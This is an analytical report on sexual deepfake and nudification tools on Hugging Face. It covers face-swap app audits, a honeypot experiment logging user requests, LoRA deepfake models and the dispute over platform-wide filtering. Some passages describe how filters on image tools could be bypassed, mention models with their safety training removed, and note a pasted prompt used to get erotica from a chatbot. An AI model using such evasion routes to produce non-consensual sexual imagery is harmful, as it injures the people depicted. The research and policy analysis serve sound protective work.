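| Unsafe: completed all four nude swaps | 68 (80.0%) | 41 (58.6%) | 109 (70.3%) |
| Partly safe: completed one to three | 7 (8.2%) | 9 (12.9%) | 16 (10.3%) |
| Safe: completed none | 10 (11.8%) | 20 (28.6%) | 30 (19.4%) |
| Apps tested | 85 | 70 | 155 |

The 70% is close to AI Forensics' seven of nine, and nine models are too few for the difference to be meaningful. The larger sample reduces the uncertainty. If the 155 apps were a random sample, the Wilson interval would run from about 63% to 77%. The apps came from a single search term in each store, so they were not a random sample either, but the researchers tested every app that qualified, not just the top nine.

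The face-swap apps could also detect misuse more easily than the image editors. To make a nude face swap, the user has to upload a nude picture, which an ordinary nudity detector can catch before the swap. The safe apps did roughly this, refusing with a message that the upload was inappropriate or illegal, but most of the apps did not. An instruction-following editor receives a picture of a clothed person, so it has to detect the problem from the typed request or the result.

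The four pairs of pictures also help show how much AI Forensics' use of a single picture might have skewed its results. Sixteen of the apps blocked some pairs and let others through, and eight of those failed only on one of the pictures of a dark-skinned person. According to the published breakdown, a test with only one pair would have found between 113 (73%) and 117 (75%) of the 155 apps unsafe, with the lower figure for the light-skinned woman and the higher for the dark-skinned man. For these apps, using one picture would have changed the overall result little, though it would have hidden the possible bias by skin tone. Daffalla and colleagues add that some apps may detect AI-generated pictures and treat them more strictly or more leniently than photographs. The same could apply to AI Forensics' picture, although a model without surrounding software is less likely to make that distinction.

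The difference between Apple's and Google's app stores is relevant to Hugging Face because both companies set rules for the apps they list. Google Play requires apps that generate content with AI to prevent restricted content. Apple had no specific policy on this when the researchers wrote, and the apps in its store did worse, by a margin that chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.012). Daffalla and colleagues suggest the difference in policy as one possible explanation. This is plausible, but the two stores also attract different developers, and the search may have worked differently in each. Nearly three in five of the Android apps were unsafe despite Google's rule, so a written requirement does not ensure that developers add a filter.

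None of the apps' store descriptions mentioned nudification. The researchers found terms of service for 106 of the 155 apps, and apps whose terms prohibited harmful or explicit uses were no more likely to have a working filter. Some apps warned against explicit pictures and then completed the swap. Popularity made no measurable difference either. Reface, the most popular app in the sample with more than 100 million installs on Android, blocked three of the pairs but failed on the dark-skinned man. An app store, or Hugging Face, would therefore have to test a tool to learn whether it has a working safeguard.

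The audit probably understates how many apps can make sexual images, because it left out those that swap faces only in video. More recent evidence suggests that the stores still have the problem. The Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify Apps* (2026), an October investigation by a group that monitors large technology companies, found that test accounts for a 13-year-old boy had access to 135 apps that could undress people in photos or put them into explicit videos. Parental controls did not prevent the downloads. People had downloaded those apps 5.5 billion times in total, including for harmless uses.

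## What users asked of the researchers' own image-editing Spaces

Bouchaud and Semenzin's third study examined what people use image-editing tools for, which testing the tools can't show. They knew of no dataset of requests from Hugging Face's visitors, so they built one by publishing their own image-editing Spaces and recording what people submitted over one week.

### How the experiment worked

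These monitored Spaces looked like ordinary image editors. Visitors could upload a picture and type an instruction, and the Space recorded every submission and returned a generic error message. The researchers neither gave the Spaces names that suggested nudity nor promoted them for sexual use. WIRED calls them "honey-pot-style", after the decoy systems that security researchers use to observe attackers.

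After removing duplicates, the researchers had 1,081 submissions in 33 languages. They classified these with Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model that processes text and images, to reduce how much of the material they had to view. They checked some of the model's classifications by hand, but do not report how many they checked or how often the model was wrong.

The researchers also do not say what they counted as a duplicate, which could affect the results. Many visitors probably typed the same few words to remove a background. If the researchers compared only the text, those requests would have become a single entry, while longer, more individual sexual requests would have stayed separate. If they compared the text and picture together, they would have removed only exact repeats.

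### What the requests contained

The published percentages have different denominators. This table converts them to approximate counts.

| Type of request | Published figure | Approximate count | Share of all 1,081 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 | 73% |
| Sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the pictured person | 83% of sexual requests | 655 | 61% |
| The same, where that person was a woman | 95% of the row above | 622 | 58% |
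| Sexual and targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 | 4.9% |
| Involved a recognisable person | 3.6% of all requests | 39 | 3.6% |

The 61% figure, which covers requests to sexualise a person in an uploaded picture, is more relevant to nudification and similar abuse than the 73% figure for all sexual requests. Some of the other 134 or so sexual requests may still have targeted real people, since a user can name a celebrity without supplying a photo. The roughly 292 non-sexual requests were for everyday edits such as removing a background or restoring an old picture.

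Many users asked the editor to show the pictured woman performing sexual acts, or to add bodily fluids or sexual objects. Some requests sexualised women in hijab, and Semenzin told WIRED that the abuse could involve removing a Muslim woman's hijab. According to Bouchaud and Faddoul, other users wanted to put women in sexual poses while keeping them dressed. Bouchaud and Semenzin argue that people should judge such requests as abuse rather than by how explicit they are.

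Few of the targets were famous. Recognisable people appeared in about 39 requests, and Bouchaud and Faddoul later put the share of NCII requests involving non-public people at 96%. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) found a similar pattern on 4chan, an anonymous forum, in posts from a board where users ask others to make sexual images for them. Requests for images of non-celebrities outnumbered those for images of celebrities by nearly three to one.

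That still leaves about a quarter of the 4chan requests targeting celebrities, far more than on the monitored Spaces. Part of the gap may come from definitions, since Cui and colleagues counted anyone with more than 10,000 followers on one platform as a celebrity. Software can also fail to recognise a minor public figure or mistake an ordinary person for a celebrity. Cui and colleagues found that a single Gemini model made the second mistake too often, so they added another model to check it. Together, the two models were right on 88 of 100 test images.

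Cui and colleagues attribute the shift towards ordinary people partly to technology. Earlier methods needed about 20 clear photographs of a person, which made celebrities easier targets. An image editor needs only one, so almost anyone with a photo online can become a target.

### Whether 73% is a lower bound

Users made the requests in the experiment to the researchers' own Spaces, but some accounts treat the results as a measurement of Hugging Face as a whole. MLex's *Hugging Face lacks moderation of non-consensual AI sexual content, report finds* (2026) says the figure describes what people asked of the site's largest Spaces. Senator Hassan's letter for the Joint Economic Committee correctly attributes the requests to the researchers' Spaces, but describes the experiment as a test of "the prevalence of such misuse".

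Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower-bound estimate of the explicit content that "such spaces" process, because they did not market their own Spaces as sexual.

This is convincing for Spaces that advertise nudity, which presumably attract more people who want it, but it doesn't follow for general-purpose editors. According to WIRED, the models in the nine-tool test were mostly presented as general editors too. If neither the monitored Spaces nor the popular ones advertise nudity, advertising gives no reason to expect a higher share on the popular ones.

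The share of sexual requests there could well be lower. Someone who wants to brighten a holiday photo has little reason to try an unknown Space when a phone, ChatGPT or the first editor in Hugging Face's ranking can do it. The monitored Spaces may therefore have attracted an unusually large proportion of people who wanted sexual edits and kept looking after other services refused them. This effect may be modest, though, because most of the models behind the top-ranked Spaces would also undress a person, so those people had little need to look further.

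The error message may also have skewed the results. Someone who only wanted to remove a background could give up and use another tool, while someone who wanted a nude might take the error for a refusal and try different words, and each new wording could count as a separate submission. But a working editor also encourages people to come back. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) found in *AI Fiction in the Wild* that some users of a free chatbot repeatedly asked for versions of nearly the same story, sometimes for months. They attribute some of this to dissatisfaction with the results, but think many users simply enjoyed the variations. The error message could therefore have raised or lowered the number of sexual requests per person.

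#### Requests and people

The larger problem is that 73% is a share of requests, and the researchers did not record who sent each one. They therefore cannot tell whether a few visitors sent most of the sexual requests.

The published percentages count requests, so the share of visitors who made sexual requests could be lower or higher than 73%. If each of the 292 ordinary requests came from a different person, and 79 other people sent about ten sexual requests each, only 21% of the 371 visitors would have made sexual requests. If the people with ordinary photos sent several requests each, the share may have been above 73%. The 33 languages suggest at least a few dozen visitors, but they don't show how the requests were divided among them.

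Researchers have seen this kind of concentration on Hugging Face before. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to ChatGPT through two Spaces and kept a scrambled version of each visitor's IP address, which let them estimate how many people sent the same message. One stock text that users pasted in to obtain erotica appeared 3,903 times but came from 211 users, an average of about 18 times each.

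Such addresses identify individuals only roughly. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) analyses a later and larger WildChat collection, after excluding addresses that probably belonged to shared networks. In the collection, 3,099 addresses accounted for 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the total, and each could represent one very active person or a whole university. The remaining 1.8 million averaged about 1.4 conversations each.

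Repeated requests also make the 73% less precise. If all 1,081 requests were independent, the usual 95% margin of error would be about 2.6 percentage points either way. But one person's requests tend to resemble each other, so ten requests from one person provide less information than one each from ten people. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

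Here *n* is the number of requests and *m* is the number each person sent, assumed to be the same for everyone. *ρ* measures how similar one person's requests are; it is 0 if they are no more alike than requests from different people and 1 if they are all of the same kind. If every visitor sent ten requests, either all sexual or all ordinary, then *m* is 10 and *ρ* is 1. The 1,081 requests would then count as only about 108 independent ones, and the margin of error would grow to about 8.4 points, giving a range of roughly 65% to 81%.

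Even then, most requests on Spaces like these would be sexual. But the margin accounts only for chance and would not correct for an unusual set of visitors.

#### Comparisons with other services

Results from elsewhere vary too widely to show what is normal. In WildChat, OpenAI's moderation software flagged about 6% of users' messages, mostly for sexual content, so about 5% of all messages were sexual by that measure. WildChat's chatbot was also hosted on Hugging Face Spaces, which suggests that the site's users don't mainly seek sexual material from every tool they use there. But a chatbot has more uses than an image editor, such as helping with homework or computer code, and WildChat's users knew that researchers were collecting their messages.

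Sexual material is far more common on the model-sharing site Civitai. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) reports that the share of pictures the site classified as "not safe for work" rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% by the end of 2024. This makes a figure of 73% plausible for an image tool, although Civitai's figure describes pictures that people chose to publish, and many of them may not depict a real person.

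The 73% is best understood as a result for the monitored Spaces in that one week. The share on popular general-purpose editors could be higher or lower, though the arguments for a lower share seem slightly stronger than the researchers' single argument for a higher one. A lower share could still mean a great deal of abuse. If requests to undress or sexualise someone in an uploaded picture came at a quarter of the measured rate, they would make up about 15% of all requests.

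#### Data that would decide it

The most useful evidence would be request logs from popular Spaces that actually produce images. The people who run those Spaces could count sexual requests without publishing any, and giving each visitor a temporary random code would let them count people as well as requests without identifying anyone. Records of how visitors arrived would show whether many came from a forum where someone had posted a link. They might also help identify automated traffic, since software can send requests to most of these Spaces as easily as a person can.

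Researchers could test the effect of the error message directly by running an editor that completes ordinary edits and refuses only sexual ones, then comparing the requests it receives with those sent to a Space that always fails. They could also vary the Space's name and description to see how much marketing affects what users request.

If Bouchaud and Semenzin kept the uploaded pictures, they could answer part of the question by grouping the submissions by picture to see how many different people users targeted. A handful of persistent users would be a less likely explanation if the 655 requests involved 600 different women than if they involved 60.

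### Whether the pictured people were real

The 655 requests to undress or sexualise someone may not all have been attempts to make NCII, because Bouchaud and Semenzin could not tell which of the pictured people were real. Some users may have uploaded pictures of invented women, and others photos of themselves or of consenting partners.

Nobody has measured what proportion of those requests involved invented or consenting people. If half did, for example, about 328 would remain, which is 30% of everything the Spaces received and still more than the number of ordinary edits.

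Checking whether the faces in the pictures were real would have been difficult but possible. Yildirim (2026) writes in *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery* that AI-made faces have become harder to distinguish from real ones. But researchers at the Australian National University trained people to tell them apart, in some cases with what the researchers called "near-perfect accuracy". If trained people had inspected every upload, they would have been exposed to the material that Bouchaud and Semenzin used Gemma 4 to avoid.

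Detection software is especially weak on real photographs that someone has partly edited. When Cui and colleagues looked for AI-made sexual images on 4chan, their general detector missed 2,363 of the 15,902 they eventually identified. AI had replaced only the clothing in the missed images, leaving the real face and background, so Cui's team had to train a second detector to find them. A detector could similarly mistake an already edited photo for a real one when a user uploads it to a Space.

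Given this uncertainty, Bouchaud and Semenzin overstate their case when they conclude that users who sent such requests were very likely trying to make non-consensual content "of a real person". The experiment did not measure how many users were doing this. Many probably were, since people have an obvious motive to upload photos of women they know, and WIRED notes that leaked data from other image generators shows them doing so.

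### Requests involving minors

About 53 sexual requests targeted a minor, or 6.7% of sexual requests and 4.9% of all requests. In their August note, Bouchaud and Faddoul write that users targeted children "in up to 4.5% of cases", which would be about 49 requests if it is a share of all requests. They do not explain the difference, which is too small to change the overall finding.

Bouchaud and Semenzin give two examples. In one, the user described a naked child and stated the child's age. In the other, the user uploaded a picture of a clothed girl and asked for her to be naked. The text of the first request is enough to show that it concerns a child, though the child may be imaginary. For the second, someone or something had to judge the girl's age from her appearance.

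Judging age from a picture is unreliable, particularly around 18, and WIRED cautiously refers to "apparent children". Because most of the sexual requests involved adults, even a low error rate could have a large effect on the figure for minors. If Gemma 4 mistook 2% of the roughly 740 requests about adults for requests about minors, about 15 of the 53 requests labelled as targeting minors would be about adults. If it also missed one in five of the requests that did target minors, the true total would be about 48, which is close to 53 even though more than a quarter of the labelled requests would be wrong. Bouchaud and Semenzin do not say whether their manual check covered all 53, though that number is small enough to review.

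Repeated requests are also a more serious problem here. The 53 requests could have come from 53 people or from five, and one very active user could have made a large share of them.

The 6.7% proportion is high compared with an estimate, cited by Cui and colleagues, that people used Grok to generate some 3 million sexualised images over 11 days, including 23,000 of children, or about 0.8%. But that estimate counts finished images, while the monitored Spaces recorded requests, including some of a kind that Grok may have refused. The people who classified the images may also have drawn the line between adults and minors differently. The comparison is a reason not to apply the 6.7% figure to other services.

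Even so, some requests were unambiguous. The Internet Watch Foundation reports that AI-made imagery is still a fairly small share of the CSAM its analysts handle, but that its volume and severity have grown very quickly since October 2023.

### The ethics of recording the requests

To collect as little data as possible, Bouchaud and Semenzin kept only what users submitted, and no internet addresses, account names or device details. The Spaces produced no images, so the experiment created no new abusive images. The researchers argue that they did not encourage misuse, because they never promoted the Spaces for it and users wrote the requests unprompted.

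A notice on the Spaces told users not to submit personal information or anything they did not have the rights to. Bouchaud and Semenzin do not describe any notice that researchers were recording the requests, or any step at which users agreed to take part. Visitors to WildChat, by contrast, had to accept a data collection agreement and then confirm their choice before they could use the chatbot. The WildChat team also used software to remove names, phone numbers and other personal details before publishing the conversations.

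Asking for consent would probably have ruined this experiment. People who wanted a nude image of a classmate would have been much less likely to upload the photo if the page had announced a study of such requests. WildChat shows that some people send sexual messages even after agreeing to share them, but they may differ from those who would have left the page. The lack of consent is easier to defend because the researchers kept no record of who the users were. But they also collected pictures, without consent, from people who only wanted to restore a family photo.

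The women in the photos did not consent either, and they did not choose to visit the Space. Bouchaud and Semenzin write that no user is identifiable from the data they hold, but they do not say the same of the people pictured. A face can identify someone without a name or an internet address, so a user who uploaded a selfie might be identifiable too. The researchers do not say how they stored the pictures, who had access to them or when they would delete them.

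This omission matters most for pictures of minors. The Spaces accepted uploads from anyone, so some pictures could have been illegal even before editing. Bouchaud and Semenzin do not say whether they screened for such material, deleted the pictures of children or reported the requests to the police or a child-protection hotline. They also do not mention an ethics board review. They may have taken all these precautions without reporting them.

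Keeping no identifiers protected ordinary users, but it also meant that if a user uploaded a photo of a child who was at risk, the researchers had no account name or address to pass on. Recording addresses would have let them report the most serious cases and count how many people sent the requests, but they would have been secretly collecting personal data about everyone else. Their choice is reasonable for a study meant to measure demand, though they should have explained what they did with the most serious submissions.

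Bouchaud and Semenzin also considered whether publishing the findings might lead more people to the tools. They decided that silence would do more harm, because Hugging Face was already popular and people were finding and using such tools while the public didn't know about the weaknesses. Their argument is fair, since a simple search on the site returned Spaces that could undress people in images.

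The researchers' decision to print some requests word for word is more debatable. They wanted readers to see that many users sought to degrade women in ways that the word "nudification" does not convey. The requests are in plain language, and a would-be abuser would learn very little from them, but a general description could have made most of the point, especially for the two requests involving children.

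## Earlier findings about sexual deepfake models on Hugging Face

Before July 2026, most research and reporting on sexual deepfakes and Hugging Face concerned files that people download, rather than Spaces they use in a browser. Many of these files are LoRAs (low-rank adaptations), small add-on files that let an existing image model generate something new, such as one person's likeness.

### How a LoRA differs from a Space

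An image model's weights consist of many large grids of numbers. Retraining the whole model changes all of them, which takes a lot of memory and computing power. Someone who makes a LoRA leaves each original grid *W* as it is and trains two much smaller grids, *B* and *A*. The software multiplies these together and adds the result to the original:

W′ = W + BA

If *W* has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, it contains 9 million numbers. If *B* has 3,000 rows and 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows and 3,000 columns, together they contain 96,000 numbers, about 1% as many. With so little to train, people can make LoRAs at home. *Deepfakes on Demand*, a 2025 Oxford Internet Institute study by Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, reports that many creators of these LoRAs said they had used as few as 20 pictures of the person. One online tutorial advertised that the training took 15 minutes.

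A LoRA works only when the user loads it with a compatible base model, and the result depends on both. A LoRA of an actress might produce portraits with an ordinary base model, but it can produce NCII with one trained on pornography.

Making a LoRA takes more photos and more effort than using an editing Space, so the method suits targets with many pictures online. But once someone publishes the LoRA, other people can make new images of the target without a photo.

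Removing a Space takes down a web page, but the model it loaded is often in a separate repository, where people can still download it or use it to build another Space. Removing a LoRA would disable any Space that relied on it, but a general editor that can already undress people doesn't need one. Neither step affects copies people have saved to their own computers.

### The Oxford study

Hawkins and colleagues worked from the models' metadata (names, tags, descriptions and download counts). They generated no images, to avoid adding to the harm.

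The researchers began with Civitai, where creators can tag a model "Celebrity", and collected all 34,439 models with that tag up to December 2024. Four in five were LoRAs, and people had downloaded the models about 14.9 million times in total. The study's well-known figure of "almost 35,000" deepfake models comes from this count, so it covers only Civitai. Creators applied the tag loosely, since at least one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

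The second part of the study covered both sites. The researchers searched for models whose names included Stable Diffusion or Flux, two popular families of image model, and dropped those that few people had downloaded. They read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349 models and labelled by hand the ones meant to depict an identifiable person.

| | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
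| Stable Diffusion models reviewed | 3,872 | 7,119 |
| Meant to depict an identifiable person | 11 (0.3%) | 799 (11%) |
| Flux models reviewed | 1,286 | 3,072 |
| Meant to depict an identifiable person | 186 (14%) | 1,085 (35%) |

The finding that 96% targeted women comes from these roughly 2,080 hand-labelled models, of which only 197 were on Hugging Face. Both of the study's best-known figures therefore reflect Civitai far more than Hugging Face. The percentages for the two sites are also not strictly comparable, because the researchers counted only LoRAs on Civitai but models of every type on Hugging Face.

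"Deepfake" in this study means any model intended to depict an identifiable person, whether or not the images are sexual. About 257 of the hand-labelled models had names that suggested sexual content, mostly because the person was an adult performer. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that many creators concealed a sexual purpose to stay within the sites' rules. That is plausible, since 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models on Civitai were tagged "sexy" and only 0.2% were tagged "nude", although some people may use "sexy" for a clothed portrait.

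Download counts are a poor measure of use, because a person may never open a downloaded file or may make thousands of images with it, and neither site would have a record of this. Hugging Face also publishes downloads only for the past month, whereas Civitai gives a lifetime total, which may make Hugging Face look better than it should. The researchers would also have missed any model with an uninformative name, and within months people were uploading such models to Hugging Face in large numbers.

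### The re-uploads from Civitai

In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from its payment processors. It gave creators a short period before removing the models. Users were already organising on the chat service Discord to save them, and they re-uploaded many to Hugging Face.

That July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported the first count. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich, who had studied Civitai, gave the reporter a list of at least 50,000 models that the site had deleted. The reporter looked them up on a website that the archivists had built and found over 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. Their pages had names like "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity would not have turned them up.

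The count covers models of real people, which are not necessarily sexual. Two depicted Vladimir Putin, and 404 Media acknowledged that people might use those for satire. Most of the rest depicted female celebrities, and the outlet's earlier reporting had shown people using such models on Civitai to make NCII.

Wagner and Cetinic's list also included each deleted file's hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. An exact copy has the same hash whatever its name, so Hugging Face could have used the list to look for copies of the deleted models without opening each page. This would not have caught altered files, and someone would still have had to decide which models broke the rules.

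A later study shows how much a search of Hugging Face can miss. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) looked for image models that their creators openly advertised for uses the major model-sharing sites prohibit or restrict. They found 621 by searching Hugging Face itself, but links from an archive site led them to 3,820 model files on Hugging Face, in 942 repositories belonging to 424 accounts. Two of the repositories contained the same 9,982 files, so removing one would have left every file available in the other.

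The 3,820 files are not an update of 404 Media's count of 5,000, because Wang and colleagues included pornographic drawings and models of copyrighted characters. Only 935 of the 23,947 models they collected across eight sites depicted real people.

In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues found a larger number, over 29,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face, by searching for words that people often use as code for abusive material. One of the words was "realistic", which also describes many harmless models, and the researchers accept that a match doesn't show what a model is for.

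Some of the sharing may have moved to 4chan after Civitai's ban. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) reports a rise in posts sharing such models and tools there in July and August 2025, and suggests the ban as a possible cause. The timing fits, but two months is a long delay and the rise did not last. I think the ban probably still reduced access, because the re-uploads that 404 Media found amounted to roughly a tenth of the known deletions, and people needed a separate website to find them.

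### How Hugging Face built its rules

Hugging Face wrote its rules for models in stages, according to archived documents examined in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023). Its first terms of service, from May 2021, only prohibited content that was misleading or unlawful or that infringed anyone's rights, and allowed the company to remove content at its discretion.

Hugging Face's first serious test came in the summer of 2022, over a language model rather than sexual images. Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher, trained the model on posts from 4chan, used it to post more than 30,000 messages there, and uploaded it to Hugging Face. The company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the experiment inappropriate but at first offered to keep the model online with more warnings and without its browser demo. The company later blocked access completely, and one user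 objected that "a model is a tool".

A content policy followed in August 2022. It set rules for what people wrote on the site but only invited public discussion of models and datasets. In June 2023 the company replaced this policy with one set of restrictions for all content. These covered sexual content made without the consent of the people represented and, more broadly, any content published without their explicit consent.

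Hugging Face applied its consent requirement unevenly. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*, a co-founder removed a model that imitated the Chinese president's singing, citing in part the terms of use, which prohibited impersonation without consent. Similar models of Joe Biden's voice stayed online.

By July 2025 it was unclear whether a model of a real person's likeness broke Hugging Face's rules. Hawkins and colleagues, citing the 2023 policy, thought that every model of an identifiable person they found on the site probably did, since none of the pages mentioned consent. 404 Media read the policy in force in July 2025 and found no explicit ban on such models. Either the company had dropped the broader consent clause by then or the reporter did not think it covered models. The policy still banned sexual content made without consent, but a LoRA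 is a file of numbers with no picture in it, so a moderator has to decide what it is for.

Gorwa and Veale write that a platform can base that decision on what the developer intended, what people have done with the model, or what they could do with it. Intent is the easiest to judge because the model's name and description often reveal it. The other two require the platform to investigate misuse elsewhere or test the model. A platform could reject a LoRA named after an actress and a pornographic base model on intent alone. The intent behind a re-upload called "Test model" is unclear until someone traces its origin, and a general image editor may have no sexual purpose even if many people use it for one.

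### What the company removed

A week after 404 Media's count, the models were still on the site. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, then reported in *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* that it had found dozens of models whose explicit file names made their purpose plain: making pornographic images of female celebrities. One was for sexual images of an actress who looked like a teenager in the previews. The description of a video model of the same actress mentioned a film released when she was 15.

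Brigitte Tousignant, Hugging Face's head of communications, told Transformer that the company's team was "always working on identifying content that goes against our guidelines". She asked people who knew of such content to report it on the site or by email. She did not answer when the reporters asked whether the company looked for this material itself, or why it had not acted since 404 Media's article.

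Shortly before publication, the reporters sent Hugging Face a list of addresses. By 24 July the company had removed only some of the models. The video model and the accounts that had uploaded the most were still available, and those accounts also hosted many similar models that were not on the list. Hugging Face seems to have worked through the addresses it received without checking what else the same users had published.

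Kamachee and colleagues later wrote that some models had stayed up for nearly five months despite multiple requests. Transformer's article supports a weaker criticism. The model of the teenage-looking actress had been on the site for almost five months when the reporters found it, but as far as the article shows, the company had known its address for a few days at most. The upload also predates Civitai's ban in May, so the ban can't explain all of the material.

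In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that one user was hosting more than a dozen LoRAs for making nude images of people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress from both parties and a senior American judge. The file names showed that the LoRAs were for use with a pornographic base model, and none had an age restriction.

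Transformer also followed up on its earlier findings. The model of the teenage-looking actress was gone, and most of the accounts from 2025 had lost some or all of their content. But most of those accounts still seemed to exist, and other LoRAs for sexual images of famous women were still available. Hugging Face did not respond to Transformer in time for publication.

The removals show that Hugging Face could act on specific reports, but not that it looked for similar files on its own, even though a user with a dozen explicitly named LoRAs should have been easy to find. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, November 2026) reported a similar outcome, in which the company had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many others remained.

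Benjamin Shultz of the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, told WIRED in July 2026 that dozens of models on Hugging Face still named real people. The sample pictures he described showed celebrities in suggestive poses or skimpy clothes, but not nude. Shultz thought the uploaders had realised that nudity might attract moderators, and called the sexual purpose "more implied than overt". Transformer had found explicit file names a month earlier, so not all uploaders were this careful.

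### What the July 2026 report added

Before AI Forensics published its report, it was well established that Hugging Face hosted files for making sexual images of named women and had left some of them up after journalists pointed them out. Much less was known about what visitors could do on the site without downloading anything, or what they wanted to do. Reporters had judged models mainly by their names and preview pictures, and the Oxford researchers had only download counts as a sign of demand.

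Bouchaud and Semenzin supplied evidence on both points, but it is limited because they tested only nine models and recorded requests only on their own Spaces. Recognisable people appeared in only 3.6% of those requests, whereas the LoRAs mostly depicted celebrities and influencers. The number of photos each method needs probably explains much of this difference in targets.

The new report did not count LoRAs, so it can't show whether the earlier problem had grown or shrunk. It calls for a different kind of moderation. Hugging Face can remove a LoRA made for sexual images of an actress without taking a legitimate tool away from anyone, but it can't check the pictures people make with copies they have already downloaded. Removing a general image editor would also stop people from using it to restore old photos. But when that editor runs on Hugging Face's own hardware, the company could in principle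 check each request or picture and leave the tool online.

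## Hugging Face's response and the dispute over platform-wide filtering

After AI Forensics published its report, Hugging Face acknowledged that some developers of image-editing tools had not adopted safeguards, but said it was technically unable to check every request and picture on its site. AI Forensics thinks the company could easily filter these requests and pictures. Hugging Face's argument is good for the site as a whole but weak for image editors, because most of the popular ones use software that the company maintains.

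### How the company responded

Well before the report, a self-described active user warned on Hugging Face's forum that people could use Spaces to make explicit images from "innocent people's photos", and that Spaces had no strict restrictions on explicit content. The post, *Urgent Community Concern*, dates from September 2025 or earlier. Hugging Face's moderators may not have read it, but journalists had also contacted the company in 2025 about models for sexual deepfakes.

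AI Forensics sent Hugging Face its findings before publication. Bouchaud and Semenzin don't say when, so it is hard to judge how much time the company had to act. They also don't identify which parts of the text reflect Hugging Face's feedback.

Hugging Face did not respond when WIRED first asked for comment. Some of the pages later went offline, but it is unclear whether the company or their authors removed them. Removal by the company would resemble its response in 2025, when it took down some of the models whose addresses journalists had sent.

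Hugging Face had commented by 30 July, and the main record of its comments is Senator Hassan's letter for the Joint Economic Committee, which cites WIRED. According to the letter, the company acknowledged a "gap" in some image-editing tool developers' adoption of safeguards and said it was working on the problem. It also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the platform would not be technically possible. Hassan quotes only the word "gap" and paraphrases the rest, so the company's claim about feasibility may have been narrower than her paraphrase suggests.

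Hugging Face's phrase "some developers" understates how many were involved, if the code review is even roughly right. The review found output checks in 3% of popular image and video Spaces, so nearly all the developers had left them out. The company's wording also attributes the failure to the developers, which has some basis because several parties can share control of a single tool, as TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Deepfake Tests Raise New Risks for AI Procurement* (2026) also points out. But when nearly every developer on a platform omits the same safeguard, the platform's own defaults are probably part of the explanation.

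Hugging Face's fixes had not reached every Space by early August, when AI Forensics' automated test still found several that could undress people in images. The company's written rules already prohibited this use, so the issue was enforcement.

Evidence from the autumn about a different kind of model suggests that enforcement remained uneven. Stokel-Walker reports that in July the site hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safety training. In early October Hugging Face took down one that its creator had marketed for cyberattacks, but left up the same creator's other "unrestricted" models. The company did not answer when asked why it had removed that one and not others. These cases don't show how it handled image editors, but they raise a similar difficulty, because its policy restricts models designed for harm and a model without safeguards may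 have no single purpose.

### What AI Forensics proposed

In their report, Bouchaud and Semenzin ask for better moderation but don't specify a system. Ground News' coverage of the report, *Hugging Face Users Easily Created and Shared Abusive AI Images, Study Finds*, lists two specific proposals: filtering prompts before a model runs and scanning the images it produces. Vaswani's *Most Hugging Face Image Editors* adds that AI Forensics wants both on every Space that generates images, and that Bouchaud believes Hugging Face can easily do the filtering.

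AI Forensics' proposal is narrower than the one Hugging Face rejected, because it does not ask the company to scan Spaces that transcribe speech, translate text or analyse data. But it still covers "every Space that generates images", a demanding standard that Hugging Face could not fully meet if even one of those Spaces could not be filtered.

On 5 August AI Forensics added another approach, the prototype that tests Spaces automatically. Bouchaud and Semenzin write on the project page that the prototype shows automatic detection is technically feasible, and that deploying such a system would substantially reduce the risks they documented.

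The prototype finds tools that can undress people but does not block requests to them. It can examine each Space once, and again whenever its author changes the code, while a filter has to examine every request that visitors send. The prototype therefore doesn't refute Hugging Face's statement about filtering, but it does show that the company could find many of the tools without waiting for complaints. An outside group with no special access either built it in about a week after the report or had already begun work when the report came out.

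### Whether a common filter would work

Hugging Face could try to filter requests on the servers that receive them, in the software that authors use to build their Spaces, or on the hardware that runs the models.

Hugging Face serves most Spaces from its own address, so its servers receive the photo and the instruction. They can read both, because ordinary web encryption protects data only on the way there. Working out what the data means is much harder. A Space's author can write any program and choose any format, so a filter that watched all the traffic often couldn't identify the instruction. A Space built only to undress people might not need one. An author could also add encryption that only the Space's own program can undo, and some small models run entirely in the visitor's browser, so the photo never reaches Hugging Face. The company was right if it meant that no filter on its servers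 could interpret the data in every Space.

Most popular image editors are much more uniform because they use Gradio, a toolkit whose pages have labelled inputs and outputs, such as a text box and a picture. A filter could use the labels to find the instruction and the finished image. Hugging Face has owned Gradio since 2021, so it could build the filter into the toolkit.

The company has even more control over Spaces that use ZeroGPU, its free pool of graphics processors. The sample program in its documentation imports a small Hugging Face package and uses it to mark the function that needs a GPU. The package then handles each call to that function and the result it returns. In a simple program like the sample, a check at this point could read the prompt and the finished picture. Encrypting data on its way to the Space would not hide them, because the photo must be decrypted before the model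 can edit it.

An author who wanted to avoid the check could rearrange the program so that less passed through Hugging Face's package. But most authors without filters probably wanted to show off a model and never added a check, rather than setting out to help people undress women. Few of them would go to the trouble of disabling a filter that came with the toolkit, so a default filter would cover most of them. If an author did disable it, Hugging Face would have a reason to look at that Space more closely.

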